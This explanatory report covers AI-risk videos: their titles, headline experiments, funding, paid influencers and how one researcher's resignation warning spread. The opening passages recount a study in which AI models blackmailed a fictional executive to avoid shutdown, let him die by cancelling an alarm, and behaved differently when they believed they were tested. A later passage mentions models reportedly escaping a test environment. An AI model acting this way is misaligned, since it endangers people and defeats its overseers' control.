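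The detail comes from another scenario in the same study. The executive who plans to switch the model off is trapped in a server room with lethal heat and too little oxygen. An automatic alarm has called the emergency services, but the model can cancel it. Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, called the scenario "particularly contrived". According to *Agentic misalignment* (2025), a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, some models took actions that let the fictional executive die. The film's apparent source list, *Sources for No, Seriously, an AI Blackmailed a Researcher To Avoid Shutdown*, gives rates of over half for Claude Opus and GPT-4.1 and over 90% for models from DeepSeek, Google and Anthropic.

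The word "murder" therefore has some basis in the research, since many people would call it murder if a person cancelled a call for help in order to let someone die. But the executive was a character in a simulation, and nobody was in danger. According to the source list, the video claims in its first 20 seconds that a model "LITERALLY tried to MURDER a company employee". "Literally" is wrong because there was no employee. The older wording, that an AI blackmailed a researcher, is also wrong because the target was a fictional executive.

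The video also tells viewers that no one had told the model to do this and that the researchers "didn't even HINT at it". The researchers gave no such instruction, but they had built the situation to force a choice. DLA Piper explained that the models chose harmful actions when ethical options were unavailable and acted ethically once the threats and goal conflicts were gone.

The video includes some of this context. It calls the experiment a "sting operation", and nearly ten minutes in, it reports that one Claude model resorted to blackmail in 55% of cases when it believed the scenario was real and in 6.5% when it believed it was a test. Someone who watches that far gets a fairer picture than the title gives, but the title reaches far more people. At a click-through rate of 5%, 19 out of 20 impressions don't lead to a view.

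The case is weak evidence about titles. Spartz compared the video's performance before and after the change, but slow videos sometimes take off without one. He also chose to tell other creators this story because it ended well. The case does count against a common belief among video makers that YouTube suppresses videos with words like "kill" in them, since any such penalty did not stop this one.

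### What headline experiments found

Much better evidence on wording comes from Upworthy, an American website famous for clickbait. Between 2013 and 2015, its editors tested several headlines for each story by showing them to visitors at random. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analysed 12,448 of these experiments, covering 53,699 headlines and over 205 million impressions. The researchers counted the negative and positive words in each headline and compared headlines for the same story, which rules out differences in topic, author and timing.

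In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each additional negative word raised the click-through rate by 2.3%, and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. These changes are relative, so one negative word would raise the average click-through rate from 1.39% to about 1.42%, or roughly 320 more clicks per million impressions. If the same relative effect held on YouTube, where the usual click-through rate is 5%, a thumbnail-style test would need about 575,000 impressions of each title to detect it.

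Going from a flop to 10 million views is a far larger change, and "blackmail" and "murder" are both negative words, so swapping them would not have changed the number of negative words. If the new title did cause the rise, the meaning of the word mattered, or the recommender turned a modest gain in clicks into many extra impressions. Upworthy's experiments could not have detected the second effect, because they measured clicks per impression on a single website.

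Frightening titles about human extinction may not attract more clicks. Robertson and colleagues found that words associated with fear slightly reduced clicks, contrary to their prediction. Moral language also reduced clicks, words associated with sadness increased them, and the result for anger was inconclusive. The researchers suggested that fear and anger may matter more for sharing, which is public, than for clicking, which is private. If so, a frightening title could lose some clicks and still help a video spread.

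However, counting words is a crude way to measure fear, because a headline can alarm people without using any word on the researchers' list. Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research practises talking about AI risk with strangers in bars, airports and Ubers. He has found that technical terms mean nothing to them, but that they ask for more when he says "I think we might all die", a plain sentence with only one frightening word.

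Wording also has a limited effect on clicks. Gligorić and colleagues used the same archive to form 24,333 pairs of headlines for the same article, with the same picture, and tried to predict from the wording which headline had drawn more clicks. Negative words, greater length and pronouns such as "I" and "she" were all associated with more clicks. But the predictions were right only 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and at most 58% of the time when one headline had clearly beaten the other. Using four times as much data did not noticeably improve the predictions.

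Matias (2024), one of the archive's curators, reported that 22% of the tests may not have assigned visitors at random, probably because a caching service showed everybody one headline for a while and then moved on to the next. Both research teams repeated their analyses without the doubtful tests and got nearly identical results.

Audiences tiring of a style may be a bigger problem for makers of AI warnings. Upworthy's later stories had much lower click-through rates than its early ones. Robertson and colleagues estimated that the odds of a click were about 27% lower for a story published one standard deviation later in the site's life, whereas a one-standard-deviation increase in negative words raised the odds by 1.5%. The comparison over time was not randomised, and Upworthy's audience may have changed for other reasons. Still, the decline fits Messinger's guess that the second film from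 a new channel was inherently less exciting than the first.

### Threat and efficacy in videos about AI

Risk communication researchers distinguish threat (how serious and likely a harm appears) from efficacy (whether anyone can do something about it). In *Rage against the machine*, Schwarz and Unselt (2024) looked for both in easily accessible YouTube videos about AI from 2018, when public attention to AI temporarily peaked. They found four recurring frames, which they called balanced, high-efficacy, high-threat and no-threat. The balanced and no-threat frames were the most common. Most of the videos were positive or neutral about AI, and the researchers judged that the videos did not adequately address the risks or what society should do about them.

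Schwarz and Unselt also compared the frames by views and audience response. As with a comparison of hits, a gap in views between high-threat and balanced videos could come from the size of the channels or the topics they cover, because different channels choose different frames. To isolate the frame's effect, a channel would have to test a threatening title against a hopeful one on the same video.

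Warnings are still a small part of what people see about AI. Free Systems' *Memes > Doom* classified about 25,000 YouTube and TikTok videos from 2026, with over 2 billion combined views. Videos in which people embraced AI outnumbered those opposing it by about 3 to 1. Existential risk made up 8% of the opposing content, behind creative theft at 22%, deepfakes and misinformation at 19%, and job losses at 13%. If the 3 to 1 ratio also holds for views, existential risk accounts for about 2% of all views. The sample came from keyword searches for positive and negative sentiment, so these proportions are rough.

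Many of the most popular videos on existential risk simply showed a famous person giving an opinion, such as Geoffrey Hinton in "Godfather of AI: We Have 2 Years Before Everything Changes!" A video therefore doesn't need cinematic production to reach a large audience. A well-known speaker may work just as well, although some of Hinton's viewers would have watched him talk about another subject.

The AI in Context team was dissatisfied with how its first two films handled efficacy. Messinger wrote that the team wanted viewers to act on what they had learned but wasn't sure what they should do. For the third film, released in March 2026, the team tried harder to make the next steps clear and built a web page to go with it.

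### The dispute over accuracy

One critic of the *AI 2027* film objected that it omits important caveats about the forecast. The forecast depends heavily on its authors' intuitions, so people who neither share nor trust those intuitions have no particular reason to accept its conclusions. Others who examined the forecast's model had argued that the authors' choices largely determine the main result, whatever the data. The forecast also extrapolates from a graph by METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete. Cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and computer scientist Ernest Davis have called predicting future AI from that graph misguided.

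The critic also thought the film implied that most experts agree with the forecast. In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of respondents thought existing approaches were unlikely to lead to artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. In a survey from late 2023, AI researchers' median date for such a system was 20 to 90 years later than in the *AI 2027* scenario, depending on the wording of the question. These surveys show that many experts disagreed with the forecast when the film came out, which a viewer would reasonably want to know. They don't settle whether the forecast is right, and AI has advanced quickly since they were conducted.

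Another critic, Matt Reardon, complained that the film tells a story without making an argument, and thought the MechaHitler film did better. Some YouTube commenters called the first film speculative, alarmist or too credulous about language models, but 97.3% of the people who rated it gave it a like. Likes are poor evidence of accuracy, though, because viewers can't easily notice a missing caveat on a subject that is new to them.

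Messinger, one of the film's makers, listed "credibility signals", such as citing serious researchers, among the reasons for its success, and praised Floyd's understanding and nuance. If the critic is right, those signals may have made viewers more confident in the forecast than the evidence justified.

The makers came closest to replying in their third film, which presents the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to *New Video* (Messinger and Floyd, 2026), the team interviewed people with a range of views on the book, including the US congressman Bill Foster and Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Donald Trump, and the film covers where the team disagrees with the book. This answers Reardon's complaint fairly well, but it doesn't address the caveats about the *AI 2027* forecast.

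Including more argument may also make a film harder to follow. One reader of the announcement thought the third film was too technical for a general audience, and another felt it never made clear why the AI acted as it did.

Where a caveat comes in a film also affects how many viewers see it. The average view duration of the *AI 2027* film was 29% of its length, so at most about a third of viewers could have reached the last tenth. A caveat placed there would have missed at least two-thirds of the people who clicked.

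## Who makes and funds the videos, and what the money buys

80,000 Hours spent about $160,000 on its *AI 2027* film, counting staff time, and about $174,000 on the MechaHitler film. Advertising would not have covered these costs. Drew Spartz earns roughly $4 to $7 per 1,000 views from YouTube advertisements on his Species channel's AI risk videos, according to a comment on *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"* (Abramovitch and Chen, 2025). At that rate, the *AI 2027* film's 8.9 million views would have earned $36,000 to $62,000. Much AI risk content therefore depends on donors, whose money pays for whole channels, grants to individuals, sponsored episodes and training for new creators.

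### Channels and grants

Most of the cost of an 80,000 Hours film is people's time. Messinger put direct spending on the first at about $50,000 and staff time at about 450 hours. The script took three or four weeks and is the team's biggest bottleneck, while filming took three days. The second film cost more because of Bay Area crew and studio rates, travel and props. Pricing staff time is partly a judgement. Abramovitch and Chen put the first film at $126,000, using a staff cost of about $75,000 that its host gave them, whereas Messinger's total implies a staff cost of about $110,000.

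Rational Animations, a YouTube animation channel, has spent about $4.4 million, more than all the other channels in Abramovitch and Chen's comparison combined. At least $2.8 million came from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Another $400,000 came from the Future Fund, the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, before FTX collapsed.

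Other grants go to people who work largely alone. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, launched a digital media accelerator in 2025 and has funded 30 projects through it, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. The accelerator's application form lists a planned budget of $100,000 a month. Robert Miles received about $300,000 over three years from the Long-Term Future Fund, though not all of it was for videos. Spartz started by putting in about $100,000 of his own savings and a year of work.

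Paying for popular video is a change of strategy. Over the previous decade, rich donors from the technology industry had spent hundreds of millions of dollars trying to persuade elite institutions that existential risk from AI deserved their attention. That money paid to train people who went on to work in AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government, but it wasn't meant to reach ordinary TikTok users.

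### Renting an audience

One paid collaboration with another YouTube channel got ControlAI 1.6 million views, about 200 times the roughly 8,000 views for everything on its own channel in 2025 and 2026. The collaboration was probably a Rational Animations film that had 1.4 million views in September 2025. A SciShow episode ControlAI sponsored got 1.8 million views.

An established channel has subscribers, as well as viewers who get its videos recommended by YouTube because they have watched and liked similar ones. ControlAI's channel had few of either. Sponsoring an established channel also reaches people who weren't looking for videos about AI risk, since many SciShow viewers would have watched that week's episode whatever its topic. Advocates have approached the hosts of Veritasium, a science channel with more than 20 million subscribers, and Catherine Goetze, who gives tips on using AI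 on TikTok as @askcatgpt.

Sponsoring a video for another creator's existing audience costs more per view than making a hit, but it avoids most of the risk of paying for a film that few people watch. Spartz estimated, with wide error bars, that a sponsor might pay $30,000 to $70,000 for a long video that gets a million views, or 3 to 7 cents a view. The *AI 2027* film cost 1.8 cents a view, but its makers had expected at most 50,000 views, and at that number it would have cost $3.20 a view.

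### Training people to make videos

The Frame Fellowship, in the San Francisco Bay Area, supported about a dozen experienced creators for eight weeks. During that time, at least 60% of their posts had to be about AI's impact on society, including workplace automation as well as catastrophe. Most of the creators were new to the vocabulary of AI safety. Janet Oganah, who posts on TikTok as JatGPT, has an audience that is about 70% women and includes viewers from the African diaspora and East Africa. She told The Washington Post that being in San Francisco "makes you realize who is not in the room".

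In July 2026 nearly 60 creators, many of them beginners, joined a month-long bootcamp called Plz Don't Kill Us, partly funded by MIRI. According to Transformer's *Plz Don't Kill Us*, they lived rent-free at Lighthaven, a converted hotel in Berkeley where people concerned about AI risk hold conferences. Each creator had to post a video of at least 15 seconds every day or leave.

The videos did not have to be about AI. The organisers thought that creators would make more authentic work if they felt free to be themselves, and that some would come to care about AI and talk about it to audiences who trusted them. They also wanted friends with large followings. "If we ever need to call on them, then we can," said keltan, an organiser who works for MIRI.

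Most fellows had no viral videos, and the bootcamp's most viewed video was a joke about a woman texting her former boyfriend. Avalon Warren, who has more than 1.3 million followers and used to post mainly about hair, makeup and fashion, made a video about a security breach involving OpenAI. Avisha NessAiver, a science communicator, got more than 6 million views for a TikTok correcting false claims about how much water AI data centers use. That video doesn't warn of catastrophe and, if anything, defends the industry.

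keltan hoped that the bootcamp would produce more views per dollar than advertising. CJ the X, a video essayist who mentored the fellows, called it a "multi-million-dollar thing". If it cost $2 million, the fellows would need about 67 million views to match YouTube advertising, which Abramovitch and Chen price at about 3 cents a view. They would need many more if only videos about AI risk counted. But a month of views would also miss most of what the organisers say they want, which is a group of creators who stay interested in AI for years.

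### Pricing a minute of attention

Abramovitch and Chen tried to compare channels by what a donor gets for each dollar. Both have ties to Manifund, a platform for charitable grants. In the version of the ranking for its newsletter, *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, Chen wrote that AI safety videos were among Manifund's most popular projects and that it might run a fellowship for creators. The measure is the quality-adjusted viewer-minute, divided by cost:

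score = views × length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm / cost

Qa weights the audience. A randomly chosen person counts as 1, and an audience of only the US president might count as a billion. Qf weights fidelity, meaning how well a video conveys an important message. Abramovitch set the average Robert Miles video at 1, so a video gets 0.5 if two minutes of it are worth one minute of a Miles video. Qm runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the message matches what the funder wants to say. If a funder most wants people to take up careers in AI safety and values a call to pause AI half as much, a video about pausing AI would get 0.5. A video urging companies to build AI as fast as possible would get −1.

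For Miles's own channel, Abramovitch first estimated 31.6 million viewer-minutes and a cost of $1 million (ten years at $100,000 a year), or 31.6 viewer-minutes per dollar. The formula multiplies this by an audience weight of 12 and a fidelity weight of 1, since Miles was the reference for fidelity. With an alignment weight of 1 as well, the score is about 380.

Miles replied with better data, which put the channel's total at 46.4 million minutes and added an estimated 97.3 million from videos Miles had made for Computerphile. Miles also thought the grants came to only $300,000. Those numbers raise the score to about 5,700 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. Chen answered that the $1 million included the value of Miles's unpaid time. Keeping that cost but using the new viewing data gives about 1,700. The estimates for the same person's work are therefore 380, 1,700 and 5,700, and all three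 depend on the weight of 12, which could also be questioned.

After weighting, Species and the interview podcast Cognitive Revolution scored highest. Both earn revenue, which Abramovitch and Chen subtract from costs. They estimate that Cognitive Revolution cost $750,000 over two years and earned $500,000, so subtracting revenue triples its score. A channel that broke even would have a net cost of zero and an infinite score. Abramovitch conceded that the podcast "somewhat breaks" the formulas.

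Michael Dickens, a reader of the post, ranked the same channels by unweighted views per dollar. The table's last column compares each channel's viewer-minutes per dollar with the average for all ten. It is calculated from two combined scores that Dickens also published.

| Channel | Views per dollar | Viewer-minutes per dollar (average = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| AI in Context | 36 | 2.5 |
| Species | 35 | 2.4 |
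| Cognitive Revolution | 23 | 1.7 |
| Future of Life Institute podcast | 35 | 1.2 |
| The AI Risk Network | 8 | 1.0 |
| The Inside View | 7 | 0.4 |
| Robert Miles | 7 | 0.2 |
| Rational Animations | 5 | 0.2 |
| Doom Debates | 1 | 0.1 |
| Michaël Trazzi's TikTok | 217 | 0.1 |

Without the weights, AI in Context moves into first place and Cognitive Revolution drops to third. Rational Animations ranks eighth with or without them because it spent so much. It is nearly tied with Miles before weighting, but the audience weights alone, 12 for Miles and 4 for Rational Animations, put Miles about three times ahead. Trazzi's TikTok account ranks first by views and last by minutes watched because most of its views last only seconds.

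Some of these rankings are based on mistakes. Trazzi, who also runs The Inside View, pointed out that Abramovitch had underestimated the TikTok account's viewing time by a factor of about ten. The corrected figure, 160 viewer-minutes per dollar instead of 18, would move the account from last place to around the middle. Trazzi also noticed that the 17 million views credited to the Future of Life Institute's podcast were for the institute's entire channel, which includes popular films about autonomous weapons and nuclear war. The podcast itself had about 1 million, or 2 views per dollar on the same $500,000 budget, which would put it ninth.

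The weights can matter more than errors like these. The ten channels differ by a factor of about 20 in viewer-minutes per dollar, but Abramovitch's normal range for the audience weight runs from 0.1 to 100, a factor of 1,000. Miles's weight of 12 came from asking about 50 people, mostly at two social venues or gatherings in San Francisco, which AI safety YouTubers they watched. Everyone named Miles first, and three people said they worked in AI safety because of the videos. Trazzi replied that this was simply because Miles was the earliest. Abramovitch granted that the sample leaned toward San Francisco and AI safety, and encouraged readers to use their own weights.

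Abramovitch and Chen estimate that good AI safety channels get 150 to 300 quality-adjusted viewer-minutes per dollar. By comparison, paying people the world's average wage to watch videos would buy 10 viewer-minutes per dollar, and a Super Bowl advertisement buys about 8, or 24 if an American audience counts for three times as much as a global one. These two benchmarks leave out production costs, so the channels' real advantage is larger. But the ranking leaves out channels that failed, and a donor can't know in advance whether a new creator will succeed.

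AI in Context shows how much one hit can improve a channel's apparent cost-effectiveness. When the ranking appeared, the channel had released only the *AI 2027* film, which Messinger later put at $0.11 per hour of viewing. Messinger warned in the comments that the next film would probably do worse. Its reported cost was $0.39 per hour, though Messinger's totals for cost and watch hours give about $0.42. Together, the two films cost about $0.18 per hour. That is roughly 330 viewer-minutes per dollar, still far above the benchmarks.

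80,000 Hours doesn't know what an hour of viewing is worth. Messinger guessed between a three-hundredth and a third as much as an hour spent reading the organisation's website, because viewers are less likely to be the people it wants to reach and probably pay less attention, but most would never have found the website. At one three-hundredth, the first film cost $33 for the equivalent of an hour's reading and the second $117. Even at that value, Messinger thought the films compared well with other programs that 80,000 Hours considers worthwhile.

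### Watch time or action

Dickens objected to counting minutes at all, because the hundredth minute someone spends watching videos about AI probably matters far less than the first. Counting every minute equally would favor long videos over short ones. Abramovitch replied that the effect was small, and asked when anybody had last taken action because of a video of a minute or less. Abramovitch added that books and articles would get higher weights in future because reading takes more effort.

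Abramovitch also preferred 5 to 6 million people watching an hour-long video to 100 million watching two minutes, which gives a rough idea of how small the effect was supposed to be. The first group would watch for 300 to 360 million minutes in total and the second for 200 million, so the preference implies that a minute of the long video is worth at least 56% to 67% as much as a minute of the short one. Nobody in the discussion had data on what viewers did afterwards, so both sides were relying on intuition.

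In May 2025 a small YouTube channel named Siliconversations released *This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You*, in which the trick was to email one's elected representatives using a tool that ControlAI had built. *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos* (Trazzi, 2025) reports that the video had so far led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, or at least one email per 40 views. The collaboration between ControlAI and Rational Animations had about 18 times as many views but produced many fewer emails, according to Trazzi's conversations with both organisations. If it produced fewer than 2,000, its rate was below one email per 700 views.

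Trazzi attributed the difference to Siliconversations spending the entire video asking people to write, while the other film discussed AI risk in general. The two audiences may also have differed, and the collaboration may have introduced many people to the subject for the first time. Still, the example shows that view counts can be a very poor measure for a funder who wants letters to politicians. Trazzi proposed replacing viewer-minutes with views multiplied by the share of viewers who do what a video asks.

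Trazzi, who was ranked near the bottom, had an interest in the outcome, and Abramovitch complained that creators wanted a method that gave them better numbers. But Trazzi's proposal would put Siliconversations, a channel Trazzi doesn't run, at the top of the list. The two also agree on the goal. Abramovitch said donors are "really trying to buy" thought, career changes, protests or letters to the government, and defended viewer-minutes only as an imperfect proxy.

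Counting emails has the opposite weakness, because it rewards whatever a viewer can do in 17 seconds. A change of career may take years and follow dozens of videos, and no single creator could claim the credit. Trazzi admitted that counting immediate actions might be short-sighted, and suggested comparing creators only with others who do the same job, such as introducing newcomers to the subject or informing people who already work on it. That would be fairer, but donors could no longer use the comparison to choose between funding a TikTok account and a podcast.

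### The industry's paid influencers

Groups that favor fast AI development have also paid creators. Build American AI is a nonprofit tied to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political fund that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections). In 2026 the journalist Taylor Lorenz reported in WIRED that marketing agencies were offering influencers deals such as $5,000 per TikTok video to spread Build American AI's messages about China. According to the newsletter Obsolete, which quotes the report, a staffer at SM4, the agency running the campaign, said the aim was to subtly shift public debate by presenting China's AI progress as a serious risk to Americans.

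The campaign also spread concern about AI, in this case about falling behind China. The themes suggested to influencers included threats to jobs, data privacy and national security, according to International Business Times UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*. Viewers who accept this message have reason to want American companies to develop AI faster, the opposite of what ControlAI and MIRI ask for.

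$5,000 is a lot for one short video. Trazzi asked Manifund for $2,000 a week to post about one TikTok a day, or less than $300 each. But Trazzi mostly cut clips from other people's interviews and still had to build an audience, whereas an established influencer sells access to followers who already trust them. *The Influence Machine*, a newsletter article, describes the chosen creators as making "left-leaning female lifestyle and family" content. One post ended "In the AI innovation race, I'm Team USA!!!" It looked like a personal opinion, with no mention of who had paid for it.

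The super PAC Leading the Future has raised more than $140 million in contributions and commitments from donors including OpenAI president Greg Brockman and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Its stated purpose is to support candidates, and the share of its money that has gone to influencers is unknown. At its planned rate, the Future of Life Institute's accelerator would take well over a century to spend $140 million, but that comparison exaggerates the gap in spending on paid videos.

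In its 2026 press release *ICYMI*, the Tech Oversight Project accused the network of laundering industry talking points through undisclosed advertisements on TikTok and Instagram. The group campaigns against large technology companies, but its complaint about disclosure matches the account in *The Influence Machine*.

In November, Model Republic published a larger investigation by Philip Dowdell, *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* Dowdell traced shortened links in posts on X. Many passed through the same tracking address before reaching the promoted page, and some arrived with a label naming Urban Legend, an influencer marketing company. He concluded that over 80 influencers had likely been paid to promote articles about AI in at least two dozen campaigns. Most of the posts had no sign of sponsorship, but one was labeled as an advertisement and mentioned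 Build American AI.

The links are good evidence that Urban Legend tracked the posts, and the company's old terms promised creators a fee for each click or other action. The links don't identify the client behind each campaign, and Urban Legend declined to comment. Many of the promoted articles attacked OpenAI and Anthropic as "woke" or defended sales of Nvidia chips to China, so the campaigns did not serve a united industry. Three took a cautious or pro-safety line on AI.

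### Disclosure and the charge of manufactured opinion

Sponsorship is easier to disclose than a grant or a place in a bootcamp. When ControlAI pays for a SciShow episode, that episode can be labelled as sponsored. A fellow at Plz Don't Kill Us received a month's free housing and was not told to cover AI, so it is less clear which videos, if any, should carry a notice. Yet the organisers hoped that audiences would trust the fellows partly because they didn't sound like AI safety advocates. Unless the creator of a fashion account mentions the bootcamp, viewers can't tell from the videos that MIRI helped pay for the bootcamp.

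When Transformer asked fellows about artificially creating what looks like a grassroots movement, some accepted the criticism. One, Camden, said, "That does fit the technical definition." Another, Wyn, argued that artists have always needed resources and that audiences still decide whom they like. That is a fair point about talent, but it doesn't address whether viewers know who provided the resources.

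The freedom to disagree also seems to have had little effect on what fellows said about extinction. Ronny Fernandez, one of the bootcamp's founders, said he would encourage anyone to make a video arguing against taking existential risk seriously, but Transformer's reporter watched hundreds of the fellows' videos and never saw one. The fellows may have found the arguments convincing, or they may have been reluctant to contradict hosts they liked, which Fernandez himself had worried about. Transformer is also partly an insider, since its publisher runs a fellowship that trains and funds journalists who cover AI.

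David Sacks, then Donald Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, made a much broader accusation in November 2025. He said a "Doomer Industrial Complex" with $1 billion behind it had manufactured public distrust of AI, Fortune (2025) reported. Sacks cited Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has documented hundreds of groups that promote strict regulation or a halt to advanced AI. Weiss-Blatt argues that much of their money comes from a few donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.

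The grants behind AI risk videos partly support the claim about donors. Moskovitz's foundation supplied at least 63% of what Rational Animations spent, and FTX's fund about 9%. Moskovitz and another donor, the early Skype employee Jaan Tallinn, were early investors in Anthropic. Super PACs backed by Meta, OpenAI and allies of Trump say that the safety movement promotes rules that would favor Anthropic. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI employee, denied that advocates were raising the alarm to help AI companies, but he saw "a real risk" that many were too close to the companies to propose anything that would hurt them.

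The claim that donors manufactured the distrust is much weaker. If they had, people should worry most about the danger the donors paid to publicize. But the Seismic Foundation found that the public ranked existential risk below job losses and harm to relationships. Most of the spending on popular video also came after years of grants aimed at elite institutions. The videos may have added to existing distrust, but only polls and experiments can show whether they did.

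Sacks has since launched an AI super PAC of his own. Model Republic also found that some of the likely paid posts promoted articles by an adviser to Innovation Council Action, a political group linked to Sacks. Andreessen has likewise attacked the safety movement as a "Berkeley lifestyle grift fueled by unaccountable dark money", weeks after his firm finished its own eight-week bootcamp for content creators. These activities don't settle the questions both men have raised about donors, but they do make secrecy a poor way to tell the two camps apart.

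ControlAI's chief executive, Andrea Miotti, defends paying creators by saying that there is a "massive awareness gap" and that people now get much of their information from creators. Hank Green, who took ControlAI's money for SciShow, said he wants to show his viewers a variety of views on AI. He pointed to unsponsored interviews on his personal channel with critics of AI companies' hype, with Bernie Sanders and with a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Green still doubts that AI would kill everyone, so he evidently did not have to agree with ControlAI to take its money. But the sponsorship helped get the subject onto SciShow, and a viewer might treat it as more important because the channel covered it.

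Merve Hickok thinks the money has polarised the field, an objection that applies to both sides' funding. Hickok said policymakers now see AI safety as something either to embrace or, in the Trump administration's case, to push back against. Disclosure would not solve that problem, since even a clearly labelled advertisement can make AI safety look like one camp's cause.

CJ the X suspects that the bootcamp only reaches people who already agree with it, and doubts that it can persuade anyone else. Its founders are mostly libertarians who oppose regulation except of AI development, and they offer neither the left nor the right a moral argument or an enemy. CJ has told the organisers that they "need to be losing control of the narrative". That would mean paying for videos about jobs, billionaires or family life that never mention extinction, which would score lower on alignment under Abramovitch's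 formula.

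## How one warning spreads across a network

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. Five days later, the blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reported that the first of his seven posts had 169 million views, 790,000 likes and 164,000 reposts. More senior people had left AI companies with similar warnings since 2023, but none of their posts spread nearly as far.

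### What Coxon wrote

Coxon worked on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from huge amounts of text. He did this for three years, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He said the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that many executives who sounded sensible in the press had told him privately they were afraid. He suggested the remedy might include a temporary ban on making models more capable.

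According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), Coxon argued that researchers can see the hazards but carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. He did not say that the companies' safety work was fake. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its rivals, but he worried that it might cut corners later.

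About two-thirds of the post's 169 million views came within roughly a day. On 9 September, PBS News Hour's *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026) reported more than 70 million views, and Axios reported over 115 million. *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the post had passed 150 million by the following afternoon. By the weekend, it was gaining at most about 7 million a day.

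### Colleagues, the chief executive and politicians

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on aligning AI with human intentions, wrote that evening that Coxon was correct, and in the same post put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. He also said that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. His post came about 83 minutes after Coxon's first, judging by the links to both in Lambert's *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (2026), because X's post numbers encode the time of posting. Lichtenberg reported that two other Anthropic safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, also backed Coxon's account, which Benton called "broadly accurate".

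Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay on 12 September calling for the leading companies to slow down. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns* reports his warning that rogue AI agents working together might control the internet within six months. The next day he told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him," according to paddo. They agreed less about the remedy, because Amodei wrote that pacing development does not mean halting training or technical progress. The essay may have been in preparation before Coxon resigned, since paddo says its launch involved four chief executives.

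The Wall Street Journal had interviewed Coxon in advance and published an exclusive on the day he posted. Interviews with CBS and ABC followed, and the singer Sheryl Crow urged her Instagram followers to take him seriously. Forlini, who reports on AI for Fortune, was asked about "the impending AI apocalypse" in a group chat of reporters who don't cover technology. That is one anecdote, but it suggests that the post had reached people outside the circles that usually discuss AI risk, which the excerpt from Bernie Sanders's video earlier that year apparently had not.

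Some reports changed the warning as they passed it on. Coxon described what other people believed, but Forlini's headline attributed to Coxon himself the claim that AI could kill everyone by 2030. PBS News Hour's presenter credited Hubinger's 10% estimate to Coxon. The summary of paddo's post says that Hubinger put the risk above 10% "this decade", though Hubinger had written "within the next decade", which runs to 2036. ABC News' *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace* (2026) called Coxon a safety researcher, which he was not. People who saw only these versions could easily have thought that the danger was nearer than the original posts said, or that Coxon was more of a specialist in it.

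Politicians from both American parties responded within about two days. Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and Republican representative Anna Paulina Luna called for a special session of Congress on AI, according to ContentGrip's *One resignation, 115 million views, and a Senate briefing*. Sanders said he would pursue legislation to pause advanced AI and arranged a private Senate briefing for 16 September. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for a multinational treaty on superintelligence.

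It is hard to tell how much of this the post caused. Sanders had filmed a briefing on superintelligence months earlier and, according to paddo, was already drafting a bill. The Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal was pressing OpenAI about a separate security incident. Cruz and Luna are better evidence of an effect, although Lambert thinks politicians were probably taking up an issue that was already gaining attention. Amrith Ramkumar, the Wall Street Journal reporter who interviewed Coxon, told PBS News Hour that the politicians calling for regulation agreed little on what form it should take. PBS News' *Trump pushes back as AI leaders fuel calls* (2026) reported that on 14 September President Trump rejected calls for greater oversight.

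### Warnings that travelled less

Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team on controlling superintelligence, resigned in May 2024. His post saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" got 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, left in February 2026 with a letter saying that "the world is in peril". Lichtenberg reported that the letter got about 1 million views and 5,000 reposts in its first 48 hours. Coxon's post had about 28 times as many views as Leike's and 169 times as many as Sharma's letter got in those 48 hours.

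The three messages differed more than this comparison implies. Lichtenberg calls Leike's post "nearly identical" to Coxon's, but Leike complained about OpenAI's priorities, while Coxon said that AI might kill everyone and gave a date. Sharma wrote about how hard it is to let values govern an organisation's actions, and planned to take a poetry degree, according to Particle.news' *Anthropic Safeguards Research Lead Resigns With Public Warning*.

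A warning with much more support inside AI companies also had less impact than Coxon's. In July 2026, after two OpenAI models had reportedly escaped a closed test environment, more than 1,100 people at leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and some of Anthropic's co-founders, but the request was cautious and the letter had no single person at its centre.

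### Information cascades

People often judge a claim partly by how many others seem to accept it. The economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch showed in 1992 that this can be rational for each person and still lead a whole crowd to the wrong answer. In their model, people choose one after another. Each person has a private piece of evidence and sees earlier people's choices but not their evidence. An information cascade begins when the earlier choices outweigh anything a person's own evidence could show.

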